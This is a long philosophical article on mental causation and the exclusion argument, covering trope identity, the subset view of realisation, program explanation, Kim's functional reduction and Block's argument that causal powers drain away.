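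1. Some mental instances produce physical effects.
2. Only physical instances produce physical effects.
3. Mental types are not physical types.

All three claims can be true together. Claims 1 and 2 imply that a mental instance with physical effects is also a physical instance, and claim 3 allows this as long as one instance can belong to two types. If we take dualism to be a claim about instances too, the conflict returns, but multiple realisation no longer gives us a reason to accept dualism.

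Robb explains how an instance can belong to two types by taking a type to be a class of instances that resemble one another. Suppose a blanket is scarlet and a chair is crimson. The redness of the blanket and the redness of the chair are not exactly alike, but they are alike enough to belong to the type red. The type scarlet is a smaller class, whose members exactly resemble the redness of the blanket. Robb treats elation as a class like red. Its instances occur in human beings, dolphins and perhaps Martians, and all of them are physical, though many are quite unlike one another. Within it are smaller classes of exactly resembling instances, which are the physical types that realise elation. The instance in Lena's brain therefore belongs to *N* and to the larger class *M*, which contains every decision to switch on the light.

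The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an identity theorist who splits pain into human pain and octopus pain has to give up the belief that pain is a single natural kind. Robb keeps pain as a single type, but he considers this only a slim advantage, because Kim, who favoured splitting pain, could also have grouped the various pains by their similarity.

The argument from multiple realisation can also be made about instances. Lena's deciding could perhaps have survived the loss of one neuron from the pattern, but that exact firing could not. If so, they are two instances. Robb agrees that Lena could have made a decision just like hers without that neuron, but he sees no reason to think that it would have been the very same instance. He admits that it is hard to argue about this without assuming the answer. Tiehen (2019), in *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism*,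 defends an identity of this kind with counterpart theory, which philosophers often apply to statues and clay. On this theory, a thing could have survived a change if something similar enough to it survives that change in another possible situation. Whether something is similar enough may depend on whether we call the thing a statue or a lump of clay. So even if the decision and the firing are one instance, it could be true that the decision would have survived and the firing would not.

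### One event as an instance of two properties

Cynthia and Graham Macdonald, in *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, hold a related view that does not use tropes. Like Kim, they take an event to be an object's having a property at a time, but they think one event can be an instance of two properties. A red thing needs nothing further to be coloured, so its being red and its being coloured are one instance of two properties.

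Their example from biology is closer to Lena's case, because the two properties have no logical connection. Three butterflies have bottle-green wings. The first has them because the colour warned predators that its ancestors tasted awful, and the second because the colour hid its ancestors among green leaves. In the third, the colour has never had any biological effect. The first butterfly's warning colouring is its green colouring, given that history, and not something it has in addition.

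On this view, Lena's decision is efficacious because it is the neural event. The Macdonalds add that *M* is relevant only if it belongs to a pattern that connects it with effects of the right type. They need this condition because their account of efficacy is very permissive. Suppose that a lump of putty lying on a wire mesh changes shape and expands at the same moment, and then falls through. If the change of shape and the expansion are one event, the expansion caused the fall. The Macdonalds accept this but deny that expansion is relevant, because any lump that took on the new shape would fall through, whereas another lump might expand and stay where it was.

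The pattern need not be a law of physics. A chameleon that changes colour to match its surroundings is camouflaging itself. A physical duplicate with no evolutionary past would change colour in the same way, but its behaviour would not have that function. The biological pattern therefore differs from the physical one, although it involves no extra forces. The Macdonalds think that decisions and actions belong to a pattern of rationality, in which people do what makes sense given what they want and believe. On their view, *M* is relevant to the movement's being an action.

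The two conditions together exclude the knife's shadow, which Fodor's test could not. The shadow's movement regularly accompanies the cutting of the loaf, but it is a different event from the knife's movement. The conditions do less well with an example of Ned Block's. When the free electrons in an object speed up, its thermal conductivity and its electrical conductivity both rise. Suppose the rise in thermal conductivity causes an explosion. The Macdonalds reply that electrical conductivity is relevant to shocks but not to explosions. But if the two always rise together, explosions follow one as regularly as the other, so regularity alone cannot establish which property was relevant.

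Moore and Campbell (2015), in *On the Metaphysics of Mental Causation*, argue that the Macdonalds' view makes too few properties relevant or too many, depending on whether events have components. If events do have components, as a brick seems to have its own redness and its own hardness, then Lena's brain event contains separate instances of *M* and *N*. The instance of *N* is enough to move her finger, which leaves the instance of *M* with no causal role. Graham Macdonald rejects this option because it replaces the overdetermination of events with what he calls "instance-overdetermination".

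Suppose instead that an event has no components, so that it is the instance of each of its properties. Then if the event is a cause, so is the instance of every one of its properties. Moore and Campbell give the example of a slipper that is fleecy, mauve and smelly. If the slipper warms a foot in virtue of being fleecy because the fleecy thing is the slipper, then it also warms the foot in virtue of being mauve and being smelly. Similarly, if a bird is the instance of its redness and also the instance of its being alive, then its redness is its life, which is absurd.

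The Macdonalds accept that all these instances are efficacious and rely on patterns to exclude the mauve. Moore and Campbell reply that too many properties still pass. They argue that if a scale breaks under anyone heavier than 115 kilograms, and a man of 170 kilograms breaks it, then the relevant properties include weighing more than 169 kilograms, weighing more than 168, and weighing either more than 168 or less than 5. But the either-or property does not fit the pattern, since a cat weighing 4 kilograms would not break the scale. The other two fit, and it is not obviously wrong to call them relevant. The slipper is a more serious difficulty, because the Macdonalds' notion of efficacy does not distinguish the fleece from the colour.

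Tropes avoid this difficulty because they are narrower than events. The slipper's fleeciness and its colour are two instances, and only the fleeciness warms the foot. Nanay says the volume of Ella's singing and the meaning of her words are two instances, although her singing at 80 decibels and her singing those words are one event.

### The qua problem for instances

In 1998 Paul Noordhof objected that the qua problem returns for instances. If the instance in Lena's brain is both a deciding and a firing, we can ask whether it moved her finger as a deciding or as a firing. Completeness suggests that it did so as a firing. Davidson's critics asked the same question about events, and Robb seems only to have moved it to instances.

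Robb replies that the question makes sense about events because an event has many properties, some of which may be idle. A property instance has no properties, since "there are no tropes of tropes". A sneeze has a loudness, for example, but the painful feel of a pain is itself a feel and does not have one. In an analogy from 2001, reported by Nanay, Robb says that a ball is round because of its roundness, and that it would be absurd to ask which feature of the roundness makes the ball round. Robb also argued that if instances had properties, those properties would have properties in turn, and so on without end.

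He adds that the objection also applies to his opponents' view. Suppose *M* is distinct from *N* but has effects because it depends on *N* so closely. Someone could still ask whether *M* has those effects because it is mental or only because it depends on *N*. Philosophers who think a close enough dependence settles this question should think identity settles it too, since identity is the closest relation there is.

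Noordhof gave two examples of properties that seem to have aspects. A house burns down because there is air around it, and more exactly because air is part oxygen. A ball makes a dent because it has mass, and more exactly because it has a mass of five pounds. Gibb (2017) answers in *The Mental Causation Debate and Qua Problems* that the substance air is part oxygen, but the property of being air is not. Likewise, having mass and having a mass of five pounds are both properties of the ball, and neither is a property of the other. We can still ask which of these two properties mattered, but that is the original qua problem about the properties of a cause.

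Gibb thinks that only objects have properties, so events have none. The Macdonalds said in a later paper that someone's having a pain has the property of being an instance of pain. Gibb answers that the event is an instance of pain but does not have a further property of being one, because calling it an instance of pain only redescribes it. She concludes that if each cause is an object's having one property, causes have no idle properties and the qua problem disappears. This does not help anyone who thinks that *M* and *N* differ, because Gibb accepts that two such causes are identical only if they involve the same property. Lena's decision could therefore be the firing only if *M* were *N*.

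### Zhang's dilemma

Zhang (2021), in *Trope Mental Causation*, grants that instances may have no properties but denies that this answers the objection. When we ask whether a kettle burned someone as a red thing or as a hot thing, we are asking where its power to burn came from. An instance might likewise get its powers from the types to which it belongs, which are classes, not properties of the instance. The objection can therefore be restated in terms of types.

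1. The instance in Lena's brain belongs to *N*, and belonging to *N* is enough to give it the power to move her finger.
2. If belonging to one type is enough to give an instance a power, its belonging to other types is irrelevant to its having that power.
3. So its belonging to *M* is irrelevant.

Whether instances get their powers from types depends on whether laws or particular causings are more basic. If laws are more basic, Zhang argues, an instance does not have its powers by itself. A black surface absorbs most of the light that falls on it, but under different laws the same blackness might reflect it. Laws connect types, so an instance has its powers because of the types it belongs to, and the argument succeeds. Robb can block the argument only by saying that particular causings are more basic and that laws only generalise about them. The power to move Lena's finger then belongs to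 the instance itself, and there is no further question about where it comes from.

But Zhang argues that if Robb says this, types do not give anything its powers. The mental type, the only part of Robb's theory that does not reduce to anything physical, then has no effects. The mental instance does have effects, but it is identical with a physical instance. So nothing mental is both irreducible and a cause. Zhang also agrees with Kim that only things with causal powers are real, which would mean that irreducible mental types are not real.

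Ehring answers the argument from laws by holding that on each occasion *M* shares the causal relevance of the type that realises it, because the powers *M* contributes are the same as the realiser's or included among them. Zhang replies that completeness gives us an independent reason to think that the physical type is causally relevant, and that we have no such reason for the mental type. In any case, the physical law is more fundamental than the psychological one.

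That reply depends on the second step, the exclusion principle applied to types, and there is some reason to doubt it. When the pigeon Sophie pecked at something scarlet, its redness belonged to the type scarlet, and that was enough to make her peck. The second step implies that its being red was irrelevant, which is hard to believe of a pigeon trained to peck at red things. So Robb could accept that laws are more basic and reject the second step. But his answer to the exclusion argument would then come from whatever justifies rejecting that step, and he could have given that answer without mentioning instances.

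Robb seems more likely to say that particular causings are more basic, and this is less of a problem than Zhang suggests. If types do not give instances their powers, the physical type *N* is as causally idle as the mental type *M*, and so are types such as mass and charge. The decision is therefore as good a candidate for a cause as the firing. Zhang has shown that the mental thing that moves Lena's finger is also physical, which is what Robb set out to defend.

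Robb published his defences of his view before the dilemma was raised, but he told Zhang in correspondence that irreducible mental types are useful in explanation. One might compare Putnam's peg, which will not go through a hole. Saying that the peg is too wide explains this better than describing every particle in it. Zhang replies that an explanation is true because of the causal process behind it. Only one process moved Lena's finger, so, at least in science, the friend and the physiologist have given the same explanation. Differences in what their hearers know can be set aside, because scientists know the vocabulary.

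Two explanations can be true because of the same property instance and still, it seems, differ in more than wording. If a baby cries in a bath at 43 degrees, one person may say that it cried because the water was above 40, and another that it cried because the water was at 43. Both are talking about one instance of temperature and one causal process. But a parent can learn only from the first explanation that cooling the bath to 42 will not help, and that is a fact about baths and babies, not about the hearer's vocabulary. Similarly, we learn from "she decided to switch on the light" not only that a particular instance occurred but also that other neural firings would have had the same result.

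### Exactly alike and not exactly alike

Noordhof and Gibb, in *The Problem of Mental Causation and the Nature of Properties* (2004), also tried to show that the identity of instances leads to a contradiction. Suppose Lena decided to switch on the light yesterday as well as today, but through a different firing pattern. Let *m*₁ and *n*₁ be today's instances of deciding and firing, and *m*₂ and *n*₂ yesterday's.

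1. *m*₁ is identical with *n*₁.
2. *m*₂ is identical with *n*₂.
3. *m*₁ exactly resembles *m*₂, since both are decisions to switch on the light.
4. *n*₁ does not exactly resemble *n*₂, since the patterns were different.
5. From 1 and 3, *n*₁ exactly resembles *m*₂.
6. From 2 and 5, *n*₁ exactly resembles *n*₂, which contradicts 4.

Nanay's version of the derivation relies on the principle that if A exactly resembles B and B exactly resembles C, then A exactly resembles C. But the identities are enough without it, because if *m*₁ and *n*₁ are the same thing, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Robb cannot give up either identity, and multiple realisation supports the fourth claim, so the dispute is about the third.

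Gibb accepts the third claim because of the role that types play. For people who believe in universals, redness is one thing wholly present in every red object. Someone who believes only in instances needs classes of instances to replace universals. If one apple shares a universal with a second, and the second shares it with a third, then the first shares it with the third. Exact resemblance carries over in the same way, but rough resemblance does not. In a long row of paint samples, each may look very like its neighbour although the first is red and the last is yellow. Gibb concludes that only classes of exactly resembling instances can replace universals. If *M* is such a class, and all its members are physical instances, then *M* is itself a physical type. The identity of instances would then imply the identity of types, which multiple realisation was supposed to rule out.

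Robb answers that the members of a mental type need only be roughly alike, as the members of the type red are. He concedes to Gibb that such types cannot replace universals. They are less specific properties, but they are still natural rather than arbitrary groupings. On this view, Lena's two decisions were not exactly alike, but they were alike enough for both to be decisions to switch on the light.

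This removes the contradiction, but it is in some tension with Robb's reply to the qua problem. Nanay notes that David Manley has criticised attempts to construct types from rough resemblance, on the ground that they revive old problems about how to group things. For example, the firing by which Lena decides to switch the light on may be very like the firing by which she decides to leave it off, and quite unlike anything in a creature with a different nervous system that makes the same decision. If instances are grouped only by overall resemblance, the class of decisions to switch on the light will include the wrong ones. The instances have to be alike in some particular respect, but an instance that resembles others in one respect and not in another seems to have the aspects that Robb says it lacks. Robb allows functionalists to say that the members of a mental type have the same characteristic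 causes and effects. That may be the best way out, but it makes an instance mental because of only some of the things it can do.

Nanay avoids the contradiction by denying that types are part of the world. He pictures instances as points in a space, with similar instances close together, and he takes types to be regions that we mark out to suit our interests. We describe a sleeping pill's instance as physical when we group it with other doses of the same chemical, and by its disposition when we group it with other things that send people to sleep. The third claim becomes the claim that Lena's two instances have the same mental description, and the fourth that they have different physical descriptions, so the two do not conflict. The qua problem also disappears, because an instance under its mental description is the same thing as that instance under its physical one.

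A drawback of Nanay's view is that it leaves no fact of the matter about whether an instance belongs to a type. Nanay is happy to give up dualism about types, since he thinks multiple realisation shows only that our descriptions differ. But Lena's friend thinks that Lena decided to switch on the light, and would have decided to even if nobody had ever grouped her brain states with anyone else's. Robb's answer is compatible with that thought, unlike Nanay's, although both allow instances to resemble one another whatever we think of them.

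### How far the view is non-reductive

Schneider (2011), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism Cannot Appeal to Token Identity*, argues that non-reductive physicalists cannot identify mental instances with physical ones. If properties are universals, she thinks, an instance has the nature of the universal it belongs to, so an instance of both a mental and a physical property would need two different natures. If properties are tropes, the identity is coherent but reductive, because on her view only physical instances then exist, and distinguishing mental from physical types only sorts them into different sets.

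Schneider is right about what exists on Robb's view, and Robb calls it an identity theory. The view is still non-reductive about types, at least if the resemblances that unite a mental type are as real as Robb thinks. Human beings and octopuses can then share the type pain, even though no physical type matches it. This is most of what Putnam's argument was meant to show. The view does not give mental causes powers beyond the physical ones, but Bennett had already said that a physicalist should not expect such powers.

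When Ella, the soprano, shatters the glass, the meaning of her words is one instance and the loudness of her voice is another, so the meaning plays no part in the shattering even though the singing is a single event. If Lena's deciding and her neurons' firing are one instance, her decision can play a part in moving her finger, and her friend has an answer that Davidson could not provide. But the view assumes that they are one instance without showing it. Nanay says that if physicalism is true, the meaning of Ella's words is also a physical instance, though a different one from her volume. So physicalism does not imply that Lena's deciding is the firing that moved her finger rather than some other physical instance that came with it.

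Robb identifies the mental and physical instances because the powers of a mental type may be among the powers of the type that realises it, in which case every instance of *N* is also an instance of *M*. Jessica Wilson's *Book Review* (2020) of Ehring's *Tropes* objects that the instance would then have more powers than the mental type, which Wilson takes as a good reason to deny that it belongs to that type. Ehring had answered that objects have powers that some of their properties lack. Wilson replies that an object with such a power must have some other property that accounts for it, and asks why we should think that an instance is efficacious because it falls under the mental type. *Mopes, Dopes, and Tropes* (2009) argues that identifying the instances secures the efficacy of the wrong dispositions. If a firing has many powers and only some of them make it a decision, a defender of the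 identity needs the power that moved Lena's finger to be one of those.

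## Can a mental property share its realiser's causal powers, or explain without them?

The firing pattern in Lena's brain can do more than move her finger. It can make an electrode register 100 hertz, and it uses up oxygen, but nobody would count either among the effects of deciding to switch on a light. In 2001 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker based an account of realisation on this kind of difference, proposing that a mental property has some, but not all, of its realiser's causal powers. *M* and *N* would then be two properties, even though *N* could do everything *M* could. Jessica Wilson has defended a similar view since 1999, and philosophers call it the subset view.

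A causal power is something that a property enables its bearer to do. Most powers are conditional. Being knife-shaped, for example, enables a thing to slice bread only if the thing is also hard. Pineda and Vicente, in *Shoemaker’s analysis of realization*, discuss the definition that Shoemaker gave in 2001:

- *X* realises *Y* if and only if the conditional powers that *Y* gives its bearer are a subset of those that *X* gives, and *X* is not a conjunctive property with *Y* as a conjunct.

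The last clause excludes cases like being red and round, which has all the powers of being red but does not realise redness.

### One mental property and two realisers

Suppose that an octopus in an aquarium has learned to switch on a light, and that it decides to do so by way of a firing pattern *Q*, which is quite unlike Lena's. The three properties might have these powers:

| Power | *M* (deciding) | *N* (Lena's pattern) | *Q* (the octopus's pattern) |
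|---|---|---|---|
| Move a limb to the switch, if it is within reach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt a second press, if the light stays off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| End the search for another light | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make an electrode register 100 hertz | No | Yes | No |
| Make an electrode register 60 hertz | No | No | Yes |
| Use up oxygen | No | Yes | Yes |

Anything with *N* or *Q* has the first three powers and therefore has *M*. The octopus has *M* without *N*, and Lena has *M* without *Q*, so *M* is not identical with either pattern. This means the view allows multiple realisation.

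*N* and *Q* also share the power to use up oxygen, which *M* lacks. So we cannot tell from the overlap between realisers which of the shared powers belong to deciding. If every set of powers made a property, there would be a property that consisted of the powers to use up oxygen and to prompt a second press, which nobody has reason to recognise. *The Subset View of Realization* lists spurious kinds as one of the five main problems for the view. Functionalists can choose among the shared powers because they define a mental property by its causal role, in this case what a decision typically does.

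Kim accepted what he called the causal inheritance principle, that an instance of a mental property has exactly the same causal powers as its realiser. Many philosophers took this to mean that the mental property has no powers of its own and causes nothing. On the subset view, the mental property has only some of its realiser's powers, including the one that moved Lena's finger.

Wilson's version concerns particular powers. Lena's brain event had one power to move her finger that evening, and Wilson holds that this same power belongs to both *M* and *N*. The event exercised it once, so the movement was not overdetermined. Unlike Shoemaker's version, Wilson's does not require properties to consist of powers. According to Bennett, Wilson wants an answer on which mental phenomena exist and are in some sense causally autonomous, which rules out both epiphenomenalism and identity. Since *M* has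 no power that *N* lacks, its autonomy has to consist in having a different set of powers from *N*.

The subset view also rules out the property of being either a firing in pattern *N* or a clap of thunder, which passed Bennett's test for non-overdetermination without being relevant. This property could give its bearers only the powers that firings and thunderclaps share. A clap of thunder cannot press a switch, so the property does not have the power that moved Lena's finger.

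### The salvo

Shoemaker compares *N* to a salvo that a firing squad fires at Smith, in which only Jones's bullet hits him. The salvo killed Smith, and so did Jones's shot. These claims don't compete, because the shot was part of the salvo. If *M*'s powers are part of *N*'s, the physiologist is like someone who attributes the death to the salvo, and the friend is like someone who attributes it to Jones's shot.

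Kevin Morris and Paul Audi object that the comparison makes the mental more basic than the physical. The salvo killed Smith because Jones's shot killed him. By analogy, *N* moved Lena's finger because *M* did, but a physicalist thinks *M* depends on *N*. Pineda and Vicente add that the salvo exists because of the individual shots. If *N* is just its powers, and we can sort those powers into smaller properties that include *M*, then physical properties seem to reduce partly to mental ones. Andrew Melnyk replies that any essential part of a physical property must be physical. Pineda and Vicente doubt this, since the parts of a cell need not be biological. They also point out that even if *M* is physical, *N* would still depend on it.

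Their other objection is that the subset view does not explain why a decision needs a realiser. The powers in the first three rows of the table do not seem to require any of the others. The power to move a body in a certain direction, for example, does not obviously require the power that comes with a certain weight. So the view leaves it possible for something to have *M*'s three powers and no others, which would be a decision without a brain or any other physical basis. One could add a principle that a set of powers cannot occur alone if it is a subset of another property's powers. But Pineda and Vicente reply that the view would then be physicalist because of this principle, whereas Shoemaker wanted realisation to make it physicalist.

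These objections are serious for Shoemaker's attempt to define physicalism, but less so for the subset view as an answer to the exclusion argument. Someone who already thinks, for other reasons, that mental properties depend on physical ones can still say that the decision and the firing share the power to move Lena's finger. The friend claims only that the decision moved it, which could be true even if *M* were the more basic of the two.

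Mental properties also have typical causes, and in 2007 Shoemaker tried to include these by adding backward-looking powers, which concern what can bring a property about. Whatever makes a thing scarlet makes it red, but many things that make a thing red do not make it scarlet. Likewise, *M* would have more backward-looking powers than *N*, which reverses the inclusion. McLaughlin objected that having a set of powers guarantees having its subsets, but not having a larger set. Lena could then have *N* and lack some of the powers that define *M*, so *N* would not realise *M*. Shoemaker went back to defining properties only by what they can bring about. On that version, a state with all the effects of pain would be pain even if it had no connection with injury, and Pineda and Vicente question whether such a theory is still a theory of the mental.

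### Whose power was it?

Audi raised a different difficulty in 2012. If having *N* gives Lena the power to move her finger, and having *M* gives her the same power, then the power has two sources, each of them enough. This is very like overdetermination, but of the power instead of the finger's movement.

*Do Determinables Exist? (2)* replies that this worry arises only if a property is something over and above the powers it contributes. If a property just is its powers, it does not have to supply them. A poker player whose hand contains a pair of aces has both a hand and a pair, but that does not give her four aces. Pineda and Vicente make a similar comparison with two overlapping stretches of a line, where it would be odd to ask which stretch a point in the overlap really belongs to.

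This reply commits its supporters to the view that no property could have had different powers. Shoemaker once thought that his account of realisation left this question open, but in *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity* he says that this was a mistake. On this view, blackness could not have reflected light even if the laws of nature had been different, because whatever reflected light would not have been blackness. Philosophers who think that laws give properties their powers will find this hard to accept.

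An epiphenomenalist can also challenge the table by saying that *N* and *Q* have the power to move limbs, while *M* has no powers and only indicates that one of the realisers is present. Even if everything that decides has this power, it need not belong to *M*, since Lena and the octopus both use up oxygen too. The power belongs in *M*'s column only if having it is part of what deciding is. That is plausible, since we would hardly say that a creature had decided to switch on a light if it had no tendency to do so. Baysan's (2015) *An Argument for Power Inheritance* argues more generally that realisation is a relation of inheriting powers, so a realised property's powers must be a subset of its realiser's. But a subset can be empty, so the epiphenomenalist could accept this too.

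Even if the power to move a limb is part of what deciding is, the friend's explanation is not empty, because the decision in the table has other powers too. When the friend says that Lena decided to switch on the light, we learn that she would have pressed again if the bulb had not lit, which we could not have inferred from the movement of her finger. The explanation would be empty, like saying that a pill put someone to sleep because it was sleep-inducing, only if deciding were nothing but the power to move a finger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of emptiness as a problem for functionalism in general. If being *F* is nothing more than being a cause of *G*, then "*F*s cause *G*s" is true but tells us nothing.

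### Explaining without producing

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit (1988, 1990) conceded the epiphenomenalist's point about causal powers but held that a mental property can explain an action even if it does not produce it. On their account, a physical property is causally efficacious, meaning that it produces the effect, while a higher-level property can still be causally relevant, meaning that it helps explain the effect.

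One of their examples is a closed glass flask of boiling water that cracks. Some molecule struck the glass with enough momentum to break a bond in it. The boiling did not also strike the glass, but it ensured that some molecule would crack it, because so many were moving so fast that if this one had been elsewhere, another would have done so. Jackson and Pettit compared the boiling to a computer program, which ensures that a machine goes through the electrical changes that produce a result, and they called explanations of this kind program explanations.

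*Beyond Program Explanation* (2007), by Cynthia and Graham Macdonald, sets out the three conditions that Pettit later gave for a programming property. In Lena's case they are:

1. Her having *M* non-causally involves her having some realiser, whether *N* or another.
2. All or most of these realisers would generally produce a movement like this one in the circumstances.
3. The realiser she actually had, *N*, did produce the movement.

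Someone who knew only the molecule's path would not know whether the flask would have survived if that molecule had missed. If we know that the water was boiling, we know that the flask would probably have cracked anyway, and that turning down the heat would have saved it. Similarly, the physiologist can say exactly how Lena's finger came to move, but we learn from the friend's explanation that it would also have moved if the same decision had been realised differently. List and Menzies took such facts to show that the decision is a cause and that *N* may not be. Jackson and Pettit drew a more modest conclusion, because they thought *N* did all the producing.

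The Macdonalds ask how a decision could ensure that a suitable firing pattern is present without causing anything. The comparison with a computer doesn't help, because running a program seems to cause electrical changes. On their reading of Pettit, Lena's having *M* and her having *N* are separate instances, and the natural way for one separate thing to ensure another is to cause it. The flask is also a poor parallel, because the molecule that cracked it did not realise the water's boiling. Pettit's example of an eraser that bends because it is elastic is closer, since the rubber's molecular structure realises its elasticity.

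One thing can ensure another without causing it. A shirt's being red, for example, ensures that it is some particular shade of red. But this relation seems unmysterious because the shirt's being red involves nothing more than its being, say, scarlet. If Lena's deciding and her neurons' firing are one instance, as the Macdonalds hold, then her deciding did produce the movement, and Jackson and Pettit did not need to concede otherwise.

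Program explanation may also apply to too few properties. Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, distinguish higher-level from higher-order properties and argue that program explanation secures an explanation's independence only if that explanation cites higher-level properties. Functionalists often call mental properties higher-order, because they take being in pain, for example, to be having some other property that plays a certain causal role. If mental properties are higher-order in Bliss and Fernandez's sense, program explanation does not secure the independence of psychology.

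### Is explanatory relevance enough?

For the Macdonalds, to adopt program explanation is simply to accept that mental properties are not efficacious, and many philosophers would call that epiphenomenalism. Fodor, who named the fear of it "epiphobia", wrote that if wanting, itching and believing are not literally responsible for what we do, "it's the end of the world". Supporters of program explanation can reply that we lose nothing we need. If the friend's explanation is true, informative and not replaceable by the physiologist's, the friend may have no reason to care which property produced the effect.

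Baysan's *Rejecting Epiphobia* gives this reply some support by asking what would be so bad about epiphenomenalism. Baysan does not accept the view, but he thinks its critics run together several versions of it. If mental events caused nothing, we would not be agents. On a much weaker version, mental events have effects, but not in virtue of their mental properties. Lena's decision would still have moved her finger, so she would still have acted. As Baysan puts it, "mental causation is sufficient for action, mental quausation is optional". He argues similarly that even if we can know our own mental states only through their effects on us, they need not have those effects in virtue of being mental.

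Only someone who thinks that Lena's decision is a brain event can use this defence. If her having *M* is a separate instance that merely ensures that *N* is present, as the Macdonalds understand Pettit, then the decision itself produced nothing, and Baysan agrees that this would deprive her of agency.

Baysan also acknowledges a drawback of the weaker epiphenomenalism. Anyone who accepts it has to reject the view, held by many philosophers of action, that a person's reasons explain what she does partly in virtue of their content. The case of the man whose two wants began in one brain event shows why that would be a real loss. Suppose that he moved his hand only to greet his friend, not to relieve the cramp. Each want ensured that he was in some state that generally produces such movements, and the state he was in did produce one. Both wants therefore meet Pettit's conditions, so relevance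 in Pettit's sense does not settle which want he acted on.

Program explanation can distinguish reasoning from luck, even though it cannot always distinguish the reason for which someone acted from a reason he merely had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that generates syllogisms at random and, after a million invalid ones, produces a valid argument that humans are mortal. The conclusion is true and follows from the premises, but the machine does not know it, because the premises had nothing to do with its reaching that conclusion. On Jackson and Pettit's account, a person's believing the same premises ensures that she is in some state that would generally lead her to the conclusion, whichever neurons are involved, whereas the machine's premises did not ensure any such state.

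### Kim's functional reduction

Kim agreed with functionalists that we can define many mental states by their causal roles, but he used these definitions to reduce the states. A functional reduction of deciding to switch on a light would have three steps.

1. Define the decision by its role, as whatever state typically arises from wanting light and believing that the switch will provide it, and typically leads to pressing the switch.
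2. Find the physical property that plays this role in a given kind of creature.
3. Explain how that property plays the role.

Biology offers a model. A gene is whatever passes on inherited traits, DNA turned out to do this, and molecular biologists explained how.

Jackson and Pettit could agree with all three steps, but they thought that *M* is a further property, whose presence ensures that its realiser is present. Kim came to deny that there is any such further property. If the police know that somebody stole a bicycle, and then learn that Smith stole it, they have still found only one thief. In the same way, on Kim's view, "deciding to switch on a light" expresses a concept that applies to Lena because she has *N*, and to the octopus because it has *Q*. There is no additional property to compete with *N* or to inherit its powers. The friend's explanation is therefore about a real cause,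 and the decision has all the powers of the firing, including the power to make an electrode register 100 hertz.

Kim secures more efficacy for the decision than Jackson and Pettit do, and he does not have to explain how two properties can share a power. The drawback is that views like his split pain into human pain and octopus pain. Likewise, if we say that Lena and the octopus each pressed a switch because they decided to, then on his view we are applying one concept to two properties rather than naming a property they share, although we can still say that each property plays the same role.

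Even Lena's own decisions might involve several properties, unless the firing patterns behind them all share the broader physical property *R* and Kim identifies human deciding with *R*.

Kim's reduction also covers only part of the mind. He thought we can define beliefs, desires and decisions by what they do, but not the way pain feels. In 2005 he concluded that such feelings cannot be reduced and that, by the exclusion argument, they have no physical effects. On this view, Lena's decision can still have physical effects, but the painfulness of a sprained ankle does not help cause anyone to get ice from the freezer.

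## Does the exclusion principle hold in other sciences and in ordinary judgement?

The exclusion argument requires only that *M* be distinct from its realiser and that the realiser be sufficient for the effect. *M* need not be mental, and many properties outside psychology meet both conditions.

Suppose a laptop puts a thousand names into alphabetical order by running Bubblesort, a procedure that goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, until every pair is right. A programmer would explain the result by the sorting procedure, and an engineer by the voltages in the laptop's transistors, the tiny switches on its chips. Ellis and Drossel (2019), in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, use Bubblesort to illustrate multiple realisation, because programmers can write it in many languages and it runs on many kinds of processor. Running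 Bubblesort is therefore not identical with any one pattern of voltages. Yet the pattern in this laptop was enough to put the names in order, so the exclusion principle implies that running Bubblesort played no causal role.

The same reasoning applies to an earthquake that brings down a bridge and to a gene that causes a disease, since the same gene can occur in cells that differ in many physical details. *Do Causal Powers Drain Away* (Block 2003) gives the example of rigidity, which diamond and glass share although only diamond is a crystal. Even the physiologist's explanation of Lena's movement could fail for the same reason. Her neurons could have fired in pattern *N* with different molecules in her brain, if she had eaten different meals over the past ten years, so *N* also has many possible realisers. If *N* excludes *M*, the arrangement of her molecules should exclude *N*.

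### Two lessons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor, Lynne Rudder Baker and Lawrence Shapiro find the comparison with other sciences encouraging. We accept that biological and geological properties matter to what happens, even though they are distinct from their physical realisers, so we have no special reason to worry about mental properties. Robert Van Gulick also denied that physical properties have the privileged causal status that the exclusion argument gives them.

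If the argument's conclusion is false, at least one of its premises is false, but this does not tell us which. Baker would give up completeness if it conflicted with the explanations that scientists and ordinary people rely on. Ellis and Drossel also reject completeness, because they think a computer's program determines which transistors let electrons through, and the electrons would have flowed differently if a different program had been loaded. But loading a different program also changes the physical state of the laptop's memory. Someone who knew the laptop's full physical state could apparently explain the flow of electrons without mentioning Bubblesort. The example therefore gives us little reason to doubt completeness, and the exclusion principle seems more likely to be the false premise.

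Louise Antony drew the opposite lesson in 1995. She thought that the causal claims of biology and geology were not beyond question, and that the powers we attribute to their properties must fit our best metaphysics. Someone who identifies an earthquake with a movement of particles can still accept that it brought down a bridge, and doubt only that it did so in virtue of being an earthquake. Geological evidence does not obviously settle this, because earthquakes would regularly precede collapses whichever of their properties were responsible.

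But the position is harder to accept on Kim's account of events. If being an earthquake is a different property from its physical realiser, the earthquake is a separate event, and the exclusion argument implies that it didn't bring anything down. Kim did not doubt that mental causation occurs. He wanted to know how it could occur if non-reductive physicalism were true. Pointing to genes and earthquakes doesn't answer that question, but it does give us grounds for expecting an answer.

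### Causal powers that drain away

Block argues that the exclusion principle has worse consequences than genes and earthquakes losing their causal power. Pain depends on neurological properties, which depend on biochemical properties, then on the properties of atoms, and then on those of elementary particles. If the properties at each level exclude those above them, all causal power drains down to the lowest level. If there is no lowest level, because every particle has smaller parts with further properties, causal power drains down without end.

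1. If the exclusion argument is sound, and every property depends on others at a lower level without end, then nothing causes anything.
2. Whether there is a lowest level is an open question in physics.
3. So if the exclusion argument is sound, it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death.
4. It is not an open question whether cancer ever causes death.
5. So the exclusion argument is not sound.

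Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues that his client need not pay damages until physicists have settled whether there is a lowest physical level, an argument no court should accept.

One might doubt that an endless series of exclusions would leave no causes at all. Block replies that this doubt only adds a second open question, about infinite reasoning, to the one about physics, and the lawyer could appeal to both. Another objection appeals to the possibility that the world began five seconds ago, with misleading traces of a past. Cancer would then perhaps never have killed anyone, but nobody thinks that this possibility casts doubt on medicine. Block answers that physicists do not regard the five-second world as an open question. Such a world would also undermine our evidence that cancer kills, whereas the absence of a lowest level would not.

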